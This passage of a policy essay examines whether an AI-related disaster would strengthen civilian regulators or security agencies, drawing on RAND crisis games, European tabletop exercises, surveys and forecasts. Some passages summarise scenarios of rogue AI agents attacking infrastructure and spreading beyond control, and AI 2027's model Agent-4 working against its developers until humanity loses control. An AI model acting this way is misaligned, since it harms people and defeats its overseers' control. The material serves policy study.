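|---|---|---|
| Sudden and harmful | Yes | Yes |
| Surprising | Probably, because earlier incidents had killed nobody | Less so, because hackers have attacked utilities for years |
| Blamed on AI | Yes, if the logs survive | Partly, but the gang gets most of the blame |
| Turns people against AI development | Likely, though perhaps only against one company | Unlikely, because the utilities want AI for defence |
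| Response ready | Compulsory audits and a stronger CAISI | More cyber-defence, wider intelligence powers and limits on downloadable models |

The accident meets more of the conditions, but it could still fail as a warning. An inquiry might blame the water companies for trusting the agent rather than its developer. The attack is more likely to speed up AI adoption, because AI companies can truthfully say that the skills that help attackers also help defenders.

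Blaming AI for a pandemic would be much harder. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI help might look no different from a natural one. The AI developer's records could show what happened, if the developer had kept them and the culprit had used only that developer's model.

These conditions are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them on a large set of disasters. They concern restraint in general, so a shock could meet them all and still strengthen the security agencies.

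### What players did in crisis games

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game that comes close to testing how blame affects the response. RAND ran the game four times in 2025. Groups of 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

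If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players might want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so the players had to choose between the two. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action.

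This is fairly good evidence that the same deaths could lead to opposite policies, but the sample is small. According to the report, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They were also playing security advisers, which probably explains why they said more about countering attacks than about regulating companies. They did want the government to be able to analyse a dangerous model quickly, which both CAISI and the NSA could claim as their job. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies.

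*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a rival's advance. Players learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players were also more aggressive if they thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which is the assumption behind Tan's low value for S.

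*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people trying to misuse them. Better outbreak surveillance was the capability they wanted most. It would be useful, but, like much of the spending after the anthrax letters, it would prepare the country for the next disease without restraining the technology behind it.

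European officials playing a different game thought more about the company that developed the AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, to carry out cyberattacks. The officials found it hard to act against a company they had publicly backed, because that meant admitting their own failure and damaging a national asset. They had to rely on the company's account of the risks, and concluded that governments needed independent experts who could test models. They also saw the crisis as a chance to win money and political support for lasting institutions.

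That is the most encouraging result for safety institutions in any of these games. But UK AISI, which stands to gain from that conclusion, helped develop the exercises. The scenario also began with a company the ministers could influence, and they lost most of that influence when a freely downloadable model with similar abilities appeared in the second half.

The longest-running series is Intelligence Rising, in which players act for governments and companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. It found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Its evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, so it is better for suggesting what might go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

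RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*, so the twenty American ones described here are a small part of the total. All these exercises are also limited because players choose a response to the crisis within a few hours, while legislatures settle budgets and legal powers over the following months and years.

### What surveys can add

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to want it regulated, even after allowing for other differences between respondents. People who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation, while political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites earlier studies in which support tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as the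 misuse of AI for surveillance.

People's attitudes in ordinary times are weak evidence of how they would react to a disaster. A frightening event would plausibly increase support for regulation, but someone who wants companies regulated may also want the armed forces to have better AI than China's.

Researchers could test this directly by telling some respondents about an AI accident, others about an attack and others about a Chinese breakthrough, and then asking which agencies should get more money and power. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, nor any survey of experts on who would gain.

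### Two forecasts for Washington

In March 2025, Leicht doubted that securitisation was inevitable, partly because computers and the internet had stayed largely in commercial hands despite their strategic importance. By 2026, Leicht had changed this forecast, writing in *Locked Down* that securitisation "will happen".

Leicht expects government control over AI to grow through many small steps. Companies would agree to informal requests, partly because they fear harsher treatment and partly because their own models worry them. Once the NSA sees models before the public does, officials would realise that they can delay a release by taking longer over the tests. Different departments would then add restrictions against theft, copying or misuse. Each restriction would start out too harsh, and officials would soften it after protests but not remove it. As more information becomes classified, the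 intelligence agencies could argue that only they understand the problem.

Governments have failed to contain some technologies, such as strong encryption in the 1990s. Leicht thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on huge data centres and on investors who need the government's goodwill. A government could also use the best AI to detect anyone else developing it.

This fits the June order and the treatment of Fable 5 well. The response to the summer's break-ins fits less well, because it produced a voluntary accord and a search for auditors. Leicht gives no dates or probabilities, and the forecast is hard to disprove because even a partial retreat counts as progress towards the predicted result. The two essays are closer than their conclusions suggest, because the first had already made an exception for external shocks.

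Leicht does not welcome all of this and wants power spread more widely. One proposal is for Congress to pass a modest law before the next crisis, because laws written during a crisis, like the Patriot Act, often hand more power to the president. Another is to build up outside evaluators who are better than the NSA at testing models, so that officials would find it harder to argue that only a secret agency has the necessary skills. Leicht thinks people worried about AI safety and people who want faster AI progress could both support this, since neither group trusts the security agencies to get it right.

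Charlie Bullock expects that a scare could suddenly enlarge CAISI, but Bullock's theory is more about when policy changes than in which direction. Transformer quotes Bullock describing policy as a series of "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the term to American policy in 1993 and found that a burst could favour a technology or turn against it, and nuclear power went through one burst of each kind.

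Bullock and Leicht could both be right. After a serious accident, Congress might establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year, while the NSA continued to decide which models to examine.

### Whether fear leads to regulation

In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue that fear of extreme harm has often led governments to regulate a technology. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people agree more easily on evils to avoid than on goods to achieve. They see some hope in the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials resumed in May 2026.

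Their examples show that fear can help, but the Biological Weapons Convention is a weak precedent for military AI. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Governments expect AI to be very useful in war, so they have more reason to cheat on an agreement or stay out of it.

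Abiri makes a different case for safety rules, addressed to people who care mainly about national security. Abiri argues that any lead gained by dropping the rules would be short-lived, that good rules often help innovation, and that unregulated AI would give enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many politicians and companies argue instead that safety rules would help China win the AI race. If defence officials accepted Abiri's argument, a shock could lead them to support a civilian regulator. But Abiri also thinks the argument for deregulation survives because it suits companies and politicians, which is a reason to doubt that a shock would end it.

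The armed forces have their own reasons to want strict safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall that American engineers developed formal limits on acceptable risk during the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, and preferably far fewer. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that fear of losing to China has since led people to accept military AI that would fail the older standards, and that enemies could exploit its flaws.

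They blame AI safety organisations as well as companies for using terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than safety engineers do. This means a shock could strengthen safety institutions and accelerate military AI at the same time. If a safety institute received more money to test models, and its tests were too easy, the armed forces could use the results to justify adopting those models sooner.

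### Two published scenarios

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner compares the moment when officials grasp what is coming to the first weeks of COVID-19, when governments went from indifference to emergency measures. He expects a huge security effort to beat China, with safety as one of the project's tasks. So far the government has tested and restricted private companies' models but has not taken over their development.

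*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company. China steals one of its models, and the US government responds by tightening security and working more closely with the company. Later, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the news leaks. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they do, because China is close behind, and humanity eventually loses control. In the other, OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds safer ones (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

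In *AI 2027*, the same warning shot leads to either of two endings, depending on the committee's choice. This illustrates how close such a decision could be, but it is not evidence about which choice is more likely, because the writers made up both. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the story follows roughly the most likely single course of events, while the writers' median estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

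The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario changes an earlier assumption by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. A company in that position could lose its lead within weeks if it stopped to fix a dangerous model, even if China were far behind. The government could remove the pressure to keep going by stopping all three companies at once, but it would need the legal power to do so.
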